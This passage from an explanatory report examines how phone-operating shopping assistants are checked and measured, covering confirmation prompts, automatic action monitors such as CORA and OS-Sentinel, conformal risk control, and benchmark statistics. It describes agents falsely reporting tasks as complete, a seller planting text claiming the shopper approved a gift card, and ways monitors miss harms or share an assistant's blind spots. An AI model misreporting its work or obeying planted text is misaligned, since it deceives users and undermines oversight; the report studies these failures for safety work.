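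The system allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which could expose data against their wishes. It refused 14.8% of the requests they had allowed, which would mostly be a nuisance. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time, mainly because it refused requests that people would have allowed.

If the same rates applied to 30 requests a week, the full system would make four or five wrong decisions a week. The more cautious version would answer about eight requests, make a mistake roughly every two weeks, and ask the shopper about the other 22. That error rate might be tolerable for sharing a favourite kind of music, but it would be far too high for payments, where the hypothetical limit is one unapproved charge in a million errands. The study didn't test purchases, and Wu and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept.

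A system that predicts approvals counts an answer as correct if it matches what the person chose, even if the person shared something the task didn't need. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce a shopper's careless approvals along with the careful ones. Prediction may help the assistant learn preferences, such as whether the shopper likes it to choose a delivery time, but it can't show that a particular cart is right.

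### Agents that learn to ask

Other researchers train the agent itself to decide when to ask. *OS-Kairos* (2025) presents an agent that scores its confidence at each step and calls on the user when the score is low. Choosing the cut-off is a statistical problem that automatic checks also face. *InquireMobile* (2025) introduces a test of whether phone agents consult the user when they should, and most existing agents scored close to zero. The paper also describes an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. This agent asked much more reliably.

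A trained agent could ask about the nut cereal but not about the unchanged milk. If training penalizes needless questions too heavily, the agent will learn to guess, and if it penalizes them too lightly, the agent will interrupt constantly. A test therefore has to count both the necessary questions the agent failed to ask and the needless ones it asked. Planted text is another risk, because a sauce seller could write that the shopper has already approved the gift card. Training may reduce the number of prompts before checkout, but the agent should still hand control to the user at payment, even when it is confident.

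### When approval becomes blame

A confirmation prompt may protect the assistant's maker more than the user. Google holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes and tells them to review confirmation requests closely. But designers know that people approve prompts without reading them, so a company could add one and then treat every tap as proof that the user accepted the result.

Some choices belong to the shopper. The assistant may not know who in the house is allergic to nuts or whether anyone will be home at five. If it stopped asking, it would have to make those choices itself. Earlier research on voice assistants, which Wu and colleagues cite, found that people wanted control but disliked excessive prompts.

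This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't make the shopper responsible for whatever happens next. An approval should count only for what the prompt clearly showed. A shopper who saw the nut warning and tapped "Pay up to $66" chose to buy the cereal, but one who tapped "Yes" under "Your order is almost done" did not, and in that case the mistake should still count in the assistant's error rate.

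The maker can also measure how well its prompts work. It could recruit volunteers, put the wrong cereal or address in some of their test orders, and count how many notice before paying. The errors should be rare, because volunteers who see one in every few orders will check more carefully than people do at home. If a quarter of them miss the nut cereal, the maker can claim in its assurance case that the prompt stops three quarters of those mistakes.

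## Checking actions automatically

An automatic check is software that judges an assistant's proposed action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. A user can review a shopping cart before paying, but few users would want to review every tap that filled it. The check can examine every tap and ask the user only about the few that need a person's judgment. Its developers have to measure both the harmful actions it misses and the harmless ones it blocks, because a check could avoid missing any harmful action by blocking everything.

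Three research systems check actions in different ways. VeriSafe Agent tests actions against logical rules, OS-Sentinel combines checks on the phone's system with a model that reads the screen, and CORA gives each action a risk score and stops those above a threshold.

### Turning the request into rules

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, describe VeriSafe Agent. Suppose the shopper says, "Reorder Tuesday's groceries to my home, for no more than $70." The check would work like this:

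1. The store's developer has already declared the states that matter, such as the cart and the delivery address, and which buttons change them. This takes five to ten lines of code per state.
2. A language model translates the request into a rule: Cart(items = Tuesday's) and Delivery(address = Home) and Payment(total ≤ 70) → Place order.
3. Software checks the rule's grammar. A model then translates the rule back into English, and another compares the result with the request.
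4. When the assistant proposes a tap, code inside the app holds it back and reports the change it would make. Ordinary logic tests that change against the rule.
5. If a minor step doesn't fit, the assistant gets a warning but may go ahead, since a cart with one apple may be on its way to three. Before a critical step, such as placing the order, every condition must hold or the check blocks the tap.

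The test of VeriSafe Agent used 300 instructions in 18 apps. For half of them, the recorded actions matched the instruction. The other half had a changed detail, such as "newly released books" instead of "top-selling books", which made the same actions wrong. The better version, which could draw on a memory of rules that had worked before, flagged 4 of the 150 correct runs (2.7%) and missed 1 of the 150 wrong ones (0.7%). Without that memory, overall accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.3%.

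For comparison, GPT-4o reviewed every action, either before or after it ran. Reviewing afterwards worked about as well on simple tasks, but it can't stop a payment. Reviewing beforehand raised false alarms on 60% of the correct runs in the hardest set, where tasks averaged 19 steps. It was also slow and roughly doubled the assistant's running costs. VeriSafe Agent uses a model only at the start and adds about the same delay to a long task as to a short one.

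These results depend on accurate descriptions of the apps. Lee and colleagues had no access to the commercial apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand. In practice each developer would have to do this work, and a store that objects to assistants has little reason to do it.

The rule also covers only what the shopper said. "Reorder last week's groceries" doesn't include an address, so the resulting rule might allow a delivery to the shopper's mother. The assistant itself marks which actions are critical. If it mistakes "Buy now" for "Continue", it may not mark the tap, which will then trigger a warning at most.

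### Combining system checks with a model

OS-Sentinel works without help from an app's developer. Its first part uses fixed rules. It computes a short code from the size, owner and modification time of system files, and if the code changes during a step, something has altered those files. It also searches the screen for sensitive words, such as "passport", and for patterns such as card numbers. Its second part is a model that judges whether the screen and the action are safe in context. In the standard mode, OS-Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does.

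The rules and the model catch different problems. The rules can catch a change to a system file that may never appear on the screen, but they would miss a delivery to the wrong house, which changes no system file and involves no suspicious word. For the grocery order, the model would do nearly all the useful checking, and the rules might even flag an ordinary checkout page because it shows card details.

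Sun and colleagues tested OS-Sentinel on their MobileRisk benchmark. Half of the benchmark's safe sessions are corrected versions of unsafe ones, which makes them hard to tell apart. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, OS-Sentinel classified 71.7% of sessions correctly, compared with 60.2% for the same model judging alone, 54.5% for a set of existing rules, and the 50% expected from random guessing.

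The published scores don't include false-alarm rates, but these rates can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 figures because the benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions. OS-Sentinel, which adds system checks to the model, caught about 77% of the unsafe sessions, compared with about 53% for the model alone. Both raised false alarms on about 33% of the safe sessions. Some of the false alarms came from harmless requests, such as clearing an app's cache to free up space.

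Locating the first unsafe step was much harder. The best version scored 31.4 out of 100 on a test where a guess three steps off earned nothing. Even this test was easier than it should have been, because the model's instructions included the next screen. The file comparison also needs a reading from after the step. As tested, OS-Sentinel therefore works partly by detecting harm that has just happened, so it could stop a task from going further but couldn't reverse a payment.

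Its speed is also disputed. Sun and colleagues report that it takes an average of 66 milliseconds per check, but its step-by-step checking is often too slow for practical use, according to *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A cloud model that reads screenshots usually takes longer than 66 milliseconds. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) measured a median of 5.1 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash in a similar role.

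### Scoring the risk of each action

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates estimating an action's risk from deciding how much risk to accept. A model called the Guardian reads the user's request, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, then gives the action a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the problem and chooses whether to abort, ask the user or have the assistant think again. Both models treat the original request as fixed and any text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions.

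Models' scores are often badly calibrated, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm. CORA therefore sets its threshold by conformal risk control, a statistical method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The method works even if the scores are poor, although they will then cause more needless stops.

The maker first collects labelled examples that the Guardian hasn't trained on, then chooses the least restrictive threshold for which

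(n / (n + 1)) · R(τ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of calibration cases, which for CORA are proposed actions that someone has labelled harmful or harmless.
- τ (tau) is the threshold. A higher τ lets more actions through.
- R(τ) is the average loss over the n cases at that threshold. In CORA, the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the check lets it through, and 0 otherwise.
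- B is the largest loss that a single case can have, here 1.
- α (alpha) is the target, the highest average loss that the maker will accept.

If n = 999, B = 1 and α = 0.01, and k harmful actions get through in calibration, the average loss is k/999 and the left side becomes k/1,000 + 1/1,000. This is at most 0.01 when k is 9 or less. Suppose 40 of the 999 actions are harmful. As the maker raises the threshold from zero, the harmful actions with the lowest scores get through first. If the tenth-lowest score is 0.31, the threshold must stay below 0.31. The check then stops the other 31 harmful actions, along with every harmless action that scored above the threshold.

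Adding B/(n + 1) amounts to assuming that the next, unseen action will go as badly as possible. If the maker could include that action in the calibration set, it could choose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 actions at or below α. The formula's threshold is at least as strict, because it already allows for the worst possible loss on the new action. If each of the n + 1 actions was equally likely to be the new one, the new action's expected loss is therefore also at most α.

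The first of this argument's two assumptions is that loss never rises as the threshold tightens. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this allows a search from aggressive settings to cautious ones to stop at the first that meets the target. CORA's loss has this property by definition, because a blocked action counts as harmless. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof can instead rely on a broader condition, stability, which roughly means that no single case has much influence on the result. A method whose loss can rise as the threshold tightens would need its own proof of stability.

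The second assumption is exchangeability, which means that future cases resemble the calibration cases enough that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference.

The formula has two practical limits when harms are rare. First, B/(n + 1) alone must be no greater than α, so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled cases, with no harmful action getting through. Second, a 1% target gives no protection when fewer than 1% of an assistant's actions are harmful to begin with. If the 999 actions in the example had included only nine harmful ones, the formula would have allowed a threshold of 1, which stops nothing.

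### What CORA guarantees

If both assumptions hold, the expected share of proposed actions that are harmful and get past the Guardian is at most α. This guarantee applies per action. A grocery order may take 30 actions, so at α = 0.01 it would allow an average of 0.3 harmful actions per order, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 30%. The claims for the grocery order concern whole errands, so CORA's figure can't support them directly. A maker could instead treat each errand as one calibration case, with a loss of 1 if any harmful action got through, but it would then need to label a large number of errands.

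Feng and colleagues also say a 1% target means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is a stronger claim than they prove. If the assistant proposes 1,000 actions and the check lets 500 run, ten of them harmful, those ten are 1% of the proposed actions but 2% of the actions that ran.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee averages over the possible calibration sets as well as the new cases. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold that lets through more harm than the target allows, and the maker might not know.

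The guarantee also doesn't cover the Diagnostician. In a test on 1,075 held-out cases with a target harm rate of 5%, the Guardian and its threshold let harmful actions through in 2.42% of cases. When the Diagnostician handled the stopped actions, more of them ran, and the harm rate rose to 5.67%, above the target. The second figure matters more because a shopper would use the whole system.

An app update breaks the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. If the store moves its payment button, the Guardian may give the new page a low score that couldn't have been predicted from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit on harm loosens as new cases differ more from the old ones. Feng and colleagues partly correct for change by giving more weight to calibration cases from the apps people use most, but they don't claim that this restores the exact guarantee.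 The weighting can help if shoppers switch from one familiar app to another, but it can't supply examples of a checkout page that didn't exist when the maker collected the data. An assurance case should therefore treat the guarantee as lapsed for an updated app until the maker has tested or recalibrated the check.

Hostile content causes a deeper problem because a dishonest seller chooses the text, so it isn't drawn at random from past cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version of their method for the worst case within a defined set of changes, such as small alterations to an image, but nobody can list every sentence a seller might write. Keeping the shopper's request fixed does seem to help. At one threshold, it cut the harm rate in CORA's tests from 5.58% to 1.30%, but that was measured on particular examples, and the guarantee doesn't extend to new attacks.

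The guarantee also depends on which steps are labelled harmful. In their tests, Feng and colleagues used a language model to label steps. For ordinary mistakes, they instructed it to answer "no" when evidence was insufficient. A labeller following this rule could easily label the wrong choice of cereal as safe.

### Missed harms and needless stops

The published figures come from different tests, so only the OS-Sentinel and CORA rows are close to comparable.

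| Check | Test | Harm caught | Needless stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSafe Agent | 300 instructions, half mismatched | 99.3% | 2.7% | Mostly at the start of the task |
| OS-Sentinel | 204 MobileRisk sessions | About 77% | About 33% | 66 milliseconds per check, as reported |
| CORA | MobileRisk | 76.5% | 53.9% | 0.85 seconds per step on average |
| MobileGrail | 210 unsafe sessions with safe counterparts | 76.2% | 5.2% stopped too early | Median 4.7 seconds per check, on a phone |

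CORA caught about as many unsafe cases as OS-Sentinel but raised more false alarms. The figure for its delay is an average over all steps, measured on a powerful server. A step that the Diagnostician handled took about 34 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds for a normal step without CORA.

Feng and colleagues compared CORA on MobileRisk with several baselines, including a safety prompt, a list of forbidden keywords and a model acting as critic. The critic caught only 28.6% of unsafe cases, with 9.8% false alarms. But the two systems' results aren't directly comparable, because the critic's precision score implies that about one in twenty of its cases was unsafe, compared with half of CORA's. CORA did better on the researchers' own Phone-Harm benchmark, which has 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. It used the Diagnostician in 19.2% of steps in the harmful tasks and only 0.4% in the harmless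 ones. "Goal Achievement Rate", one of the headline measures there, is the share of steps that ran, so it doesn't show whether the user's task succeeded.

Sun and colleagues argue for catching as much harm as possible, because a false alarm only causes a pause while a missed harm may be permanent. That is reasonable for a single action, but when harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber justified stops. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 grocery orders contain a harmful action. At OS-Sentinel's rates on MobileRisk, the check would stop about 8 of those and 327 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 335 stops would be justified, and shoppers would soon approve them without reading. Ordinary orders would probably cause fewer false alarms than MobileRisk's difficult pairs, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall a long way to prevent this.

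Some needless stops come from how researchers define danger. SeerGuard predicts in words what the next screen will show, then judges whether it is safe. In one of its training examples, the user asks to buy a T-shirt on Amazon, and the label marks tapping the checkout button as unsafe because it leads to the payment page. SeerGuard ends a task at the first action it judges unsafe, so a check that consistently followed this example would refuse most shopping. Yu and colleagues measure usefulness as well as safety, and their check improved a combined score from 0.191 to 0.596. Any such score depends on how much weight its designer gives each kind of error.

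Zhang, Li and Chen try to solve this by judging separately whether an action is unsafe and when to block the assistant. Their check, MobileGrail, labels an action "unsafe" only if it would itself break the user's instructions, but it may block the assistant earlier, from the first action that can't be explained by the request. If the shopper asked for home delivery, the check could block the assistant when it selects the mother's address, and would have to block it before the order goes through. Opening the address page would still count as safe. The check also keeps a short record of what the user authorised and what the assistant has finished, which could help it detect when the assistant is buying milk a second time.

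To train it, the researchers built 32 apps that record the real effect of every action, so the labels didn't depend on how risky a screen looked. Before this training, the underlying model, Qwen3.5-2B, caught 64.5% of violations but stepped in too early 58.6% of the time. Afterward, it caught 76.2% and stepped in too early 5.2% of the time, beating OS-Sentinel on both measures. It runs on the phone, so no screenshot has to leave the device for checking. Each check takes 4.7 seconds, so checking 30 actions would add more than two minutes, which is tolerable if the shopper is doing something else.

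### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An automatic check is less useful if it comes from the same model as the assistant. CORA's Guardian and Diagnostician both start from AutoGLM-Phone-9B, which is also the assistant they guard in the main tests. If that model tends to confuse two similar rows in an order history, the checker may confuse them too.

The available evidence suggests that asking a model to review its own work achieves little. When Feng and colleagues used the untrained AutoGLM model as a critic of AutoGLM's actions, harmful actions ran in 4.30% of steps, compared with 3.58% without a critic. In the VeriSafe Agent experiments, an assistant based on GPT-4o failed 15 of 25 difficult tasks. Feedback from a GPT-4o reviewer helped it complete none of those 15, while feedback from the logical rules helped it complete 13. Neither experiment proves that the reviewers failed because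 they shared the assistants' blind spots, since they may just have been poor at reviewing.

MobileGrail's results show that training can make a checker better than the model it started from. But Feng and colleagues didn't compare their Guardian with one built on a different model, so it is unclear how many mistakes it shares with the assistant. Fixed checks, such as comparing the delivery address with the saved one, are more clearly independent of the assistant. They can't misread a screenshot, but they depend on the store supplying the right data.

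A checker may catch far fewer of an assistant's own mistakes than of the mistakes researchers plant in a test. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 errands, and its checker catches three quarters of the planted mistakes. If the checker does equally well on the assistant's own mistakes, 1 errand in 4,000 will go wrong. If it overlooks most of the same things the assistant does, and catches only a tenth of the assistant's mistakes, about 1 in 1,100 will. The maker therefore needs to test the checker on mistakes the assistant has actually made.

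## Measuring reliability in everyday tasks

Researchers can find an assistant's own mistakes only by having it attempt many tasks and checking the results independently of the assistant. They do this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that different assistants can attempt under the same conditions. The main measure is usually the task success rate, the share of attempted tasks that end in the state the user asked for. A high rate shows that an assistant can run everyday errands, but the claims about the grocery order are about how rarely it gets an errand wrong.

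### How a phone benchmark works

The most widely used phone benchmark is AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps. In *AndroidWorld* (2024), Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues describe how each task runs:

1. Software puts an emulator, a software copy of a phone, into a known starting state. It sets the clock to 15:34 on October 15, 2023, and loads any contacts or appointments that the task needs.
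2. The agent receives an instruction with random details filled in, such as a phone number and the text to send to it. The details can change from run to run, so memorising one answer doesn't help.
3. The agent works until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit, typically twice the number of steps that a person needed.
4. Software checks the final state. For a text message, it searches the phone's message database for that text sent to that number.

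The final check does not depend on which steps the agent took, so an agent that uses a search box can do as well as one that scrolls. Many earlier tests compared each tap with a recording of a person, and could mark different steps as mistakes even if they also worked.

To test the grocery order in the same way, a tester would start each run with Tuesday's order in the account and an empty cart. If the assistant is meant to hand control to the user at payment, a run passes if it ends at the checkout with the correct cart, and fails if the assistant completes the purchase. AndroidWorld has no task like this, because its apps need no login and keep their data on the phone.

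### AndroidWorld scores since 2024

When Rawles and colleagues launched AndroidWorld, their best agent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80.0%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 9, 2026, the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%. Each system attempted every task once, and the developers of one had trained its models on AndroidWorld tasks.

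Scores also depend on the test set-up. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports new scores for models whose developers had already published one. Qwen3.8-27B had a published score of 81.9% but scored 54.3% in the new run. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 48.3% on an ordinary emulator and 23.3% on one running inside Docker, which packages software so that it runs on many machines.

Some agents also use access that a consumer's assistant wouldn't have. Through Android's debugging connection, for example, an agent can add an event by writing directly to a calendar app's private database, which doesn't show that it can use the app's interface. Ying and colleagues counted only work done through the screen, which helps explain why agents with reported scores of around 90% did much worse in their tests.

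### Longer tasks, more apps and vaguer requests

Newer benchmarks are harder in ways that matter for real errands. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) increased the average task length from 14.3 steps to 27.8, and the share of tasks that use more than one app from 9.5% to 62.2%. In about a fifth of its tasks, the request leaves out essential information. For example, the user asks the agent to email Kevin, but Kevin's address isn't on the phone. The agent has to ask for it, and a language model playing the user supplies it. Most of the single models tested at launch completed fewer than 10% of these tasks.

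*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) builds 26 iPhone apps around one fictional person, whose messages, payments and travel records are consistent with one another. In 46 of the tasks, the agent must infer the person's habits from that history, as it would if a shopper asked for "the usual groceries". *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal et al., 2026) introduces DigiWorld, which varies an app's data, its appearance and the agent's starting screen.

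| Benchmark | Tasks | Apps | Leading published result | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 20 | 100% (November 2026) | Random details and a check of the final state |
| MobileWorld | 201 | 20 | 51.7% (December 2025) | Longer tasks, several apps, missing information |
| iOSWorld | 133 | 26 | 52% overall, 37% on multi-app tasks (June 2026) | One user's personal history |
| DigiWorld | 387 | 15 | 45.7% (April 2026) | Changing data, appearance and starting screens |

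The lower scores come from older models, so today's assistants would probably do better, but the scores still show that an agent can do well on AndroidWorld and struggle elsewhere.

Other benchmarks focus on memory. *AndroidLens* (2025) has 571 tasks, 298 of which use more than one app, and gives credit for milestones to show how far a failed attempt got. *AgentProg* (2025) lengthens AndroidWorld tasks from three sub-tasks to 10 and 20. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) uses MemGUI-Bench, which has 128 tasks averaging 36.2 steps, most of which require the agent to remember information from earlier screens. A grocery assistant needs this skill to keep track of fourteen items while it moves between the purchase history and the cart.

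Switching apps can affect an assistant's reliability as much as lengthening the task. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) moved AndroidWorld's tasks into other apps of the same kind. On the note-taking tasks, the models' average success rate ranged from 52.1% in one app to 17.9% in another. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on its simulated versions of real apps, at 50.27%, and that only 0.36% of tasks were solved by every model. A good result in one grocery app is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will work well in another store's app.

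Testing on real phones with live accounts can change which model scores higher. In *HyMobileAgent* (2026), the agent of that name scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld and 42.0% on real-device tasks in Chinese apps. Seed 2.0 Pro scored lower on AndroidWorld, at 71.5%, but slightly higher on the real devices, at 44.7%. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind, with 409 everyday tasks in 104 live apps. Live apps rarely let a tester's software inspect their internal records, so checking whether a task succeeded is usually less certain in more realistic tests. *AndroidReality* (2026) makes AndroidWorld more realistic by adding disturbances, while keeping its automatic checks.

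### Why a good average can still disappoint

If an assistant completes 95% of errands and failures are independent, the chance that ten errands all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A user who runs ten errands a week would therefore have at least one failure in about four weeks out of ten.

If an assistant gets each step of a 20-step errand right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the errand, it completes only about 82% of such errands. With 30 steps, the figure falls to 74%. To complete 95% of 20-step errands, the assistant would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

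These calculations are only a guide, because an assistant can often recover from a bad step. If it taps the wrong order and notices, it can go back, losing only a few seconds. Failures may also cluster in particular errands.

Two assistants can each succeed 95% of the time across 100 kinds of errand but differ in how predictably they fail. An erratic one fails at random, while a predictable one always fails at the same five kinds of errand and never at the others. A shopper who reorders groceries weekly for ten weeks has a 60% chance of ten good orders with the erratic assistant. With the predictable one, the chance is 95%, since every order succeeds unless grocery orders are among the five kinds of errand it fails at. The predictable assistant's maker can also find those five kinds and turn them off. Because both assistants have the same average success rate, a tester has to repeat each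 task to tell them apart.

### Requiring every attempt to succeed

A stricter measure, written pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of k attempts at a task. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has tried a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

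Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A benchmark averages the results over its tasks. Suppose 8 of 10 test orders succeed and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten orders, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Only two orders failed, so any three include at least one success, and pass@3 is 100%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that these formulas assume each attempt leaves the outside world unchanged for the next one. If the fourth test order leaves milk in the cart, the fifth order is a different task. A tester therefore has to empty the cart and restore the saved address between runs, which is easy on an emulator but awkward with a real store.

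Favreau and colleagues are among the few to report repeated runs on a phone benchmark. Their agent, Minitap, attempted each AndroidWorld task three times, with random details that they had not used during development. It succeeded in 98.0% of the 348 runs. It solved every task at least once, but only 94.0% of tasks all three times. A company could therefore accurately advertise a success rate of 100%, 98% or 94% from the same runs, depending on the measure.

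The pattern of failures also changed as Minitap improved. An earlier version attempted each task twice and succeeded in 83.2% of attempts. It completed 75.9% of tasks both times, failed 17 tasks once and failed 11 tasks both times. The final version's seven failures were all on different tasks, each of which it completed on the other two attempts. In the terms used above, Minitap became more reliable but its remaining failures became more erratic, so turning off a few difficult tasks would not prevent them.

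*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap on desktop computers. An agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. The researchers tested possible causes. Removing randomness from how a model chooses its output helped two models and hurt a third. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the requests to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. For the grocery order, asking "Tuesday's or Friday's?" might therefore make the assistant more consistent as well as prevent a wrong guess.

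Measures that count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds suit computer programming, where a developer can generate several programs, run them all and keep one that works. D'Oro and colleagues argue that these measures don't suit agents that operate apps, because each attempt changes something. For example, a shopper can't have three orders delivered and keep only the correct one.

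A further problem is that a small script can score well on some benchmarks by replaying a recording of an agent's successful taps, without ever looking at the screen. On 96 MobileWorld tasks, such a script scored 41.5%, while the model that had produced the recordings scored 32.7%. The replay works because each task always starts in the same state, so taps that worked once will usually work again. If the script's author gives the model k attempts at each task and saves one success, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k. On DigiWorld, where the starting state varies, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

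### Reading the screen correctly every time

Models can be inconsistent even when they only have to answer questions, without operating a phone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use.

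The questions come in groups of four close variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required the right answer to all four variations on four tries each. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

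Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it classified 73% as errors of visual perception. Most of these were errors in judging position or direction, or in counting objects. An assistant that operates a phone through its screen needs the same skills to tell Tuesday's order from the one below it, or one carton of milk from two. An assistant that uses app functions receives the order as text and avoids much of this risk.

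More reasoning did little to improve perception. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on the stricter measure rose by 42.4 points on maths and symbol questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. Different models tended to fail on the same variation of a question. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, while the other three variations caused few problems. An automatic check may therefore misread the same screen as the assistant, even if it uses a different company's model.

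### How many clean trials a claim needs

Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures that the tester was lucky enough not to see. If an assistant fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline case is:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

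Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is the rule of three, which means N trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

By this rule, one perfect run through AndroidWorld's 116 tasks supports a failure rate below only about 2.6%, or 1 in 39. A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one of them fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same limit. Most of the hypothetical limits for the grocery order require even larger tests:

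| Claim | Highest allowed failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right products and quantities | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Right address | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| No unwanted membership | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| No charge before approval | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| No private message captured | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

According to Favreau and colleagues' figures, the earlier version of Minitap typically took 281 seconds and cost $1.32 per task on most of the AndroidWorld tasks. At those rates, 30,000 trials would take one emulator about 98 days and cost about $40,000. Three million trials would take it about 27 years and cost about $4 million, although 1,000 emulators could finish them in ten days. A large company could afford to run that many trials on a copy of a store's app, but no real store would accept three million test orders.

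The trials also have to be independent and resemble the errands people run. Suppose a tester creates 300 carts and repeats each one 100 times. If an assistant that handles a cart correctly once nearly always does so again, the 30,000 results provide little more information than 300 would, and they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. D'Oro and colleagues found that in most DigiWorld configurations, the runs either all failed or all succeeded. In their simulations, a margin of error meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time when it accounted only for variation between repeated runs. It worked as intended when it also accounted for differences between tasks and starting states.

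Tests with very few attempts are even easier to misread. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a margin of error that still works when every attempt succeeds. After three successes in three attempts, the interval for the success rate runs from about 44% to 100%, so the assistant could plausibly fail more than half the time.

Testing is therefore a practical way to support the claim about products and quantities. Supporting the claim about payment in the same way would take three million ordinary trials, and testers might have to repeat many of them each time the store redesigned its checkout. For payment, it makes more sense to add a barrier, such as a virtual card that the assistant can't charge without the shopper's approval, and run a smaller number of trials in which testers try to get past it.

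### What a success score leaves out

A success score depends on the final check, which can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one. D'Oro and colleagues excluded eight MobileWorld shopping tasks because every model failed them in every run with the same error message, which suggested a fault in the shopping app rather than in the models. One AndroidWorld calendar task asks for the first event "after" a certain time, and Favreau and colleagues found that an agent can pass only by including events that start exactly at that time. An agent that excluded those events would fail, though many users wouldn't consider that a mistake.

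Checks can also be too lenient. If a check only looks for the right text message, an agent passes even if it also sent that message to someone else. A check that looks for fourteen items in an order would miss a new membership. DigiWorld's software compares an app's data before and after each task, so it can be used to look for unwanted changes as well as the requested one. For the grocery order, that comparison should cover the cart, saved addresses, memberships and payment records.

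Partial credit can also hide how an agent failed. One AndroidWorld task asks the agent to write a note and send it as a text message, and an agent that does only one of these earns half a point. With scoring like this, an average of 90% on ten grocery orders could come from nine perfect orders and one that never started, or from eight perfect orders and two that earned half credit for filling the cart but were never placed.

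A success score also doesn't distinguish an honest report of failure from a false report of success. Ying and colleagues measure false reports with a false-completion rate, which counts the tasks that an agent declares complete but the benchmark's check marks as failed. The following hypothetical results show why a tester should report it alongside the success rate:

| Result of 100 grocery orders | Assistant A | Assistant B |
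|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 90 | 90 |
| Stopped and told the shopper | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong item, reported as done | 1 | 5 |
| Right items and an unwanted membership, reported as done | 0 | 1 |
| No order placed, reported as done | 0 | 2 |

Both assistants have a success rate of 90%, but one of Assistant A's 91 claims of success is false, compared with eight of Assistant B's 98. A check that looked only at the items would also pass the order with the membership, which would give Assistant B a higher success rate than Assistant A.

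A tester should give both the number of times the assistant claimed success and the number of those claims that were false. An assistant that rarely claims success could make few false claims even if a large share of its claims are false.

False reports can begin with a small error in the middle of a task. In Favreau and colleagues' first, simpler agent, nine of 105 labelled failures involved text that the agent wrongly believed it had entered correctly. They gave their later agent, Minitap, software that reads typed text back from the screen and compares it with what the agent meant to type. The software found 14 mismatches in 387 checks, but the agent corrected only two of them, even though the software had pointed them out. In a grocery order, a mismatch could put the wrong flat number in the delivery address, so the assistant shouldn't be able to continue until the text matches.

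## Testing for unsafe actions

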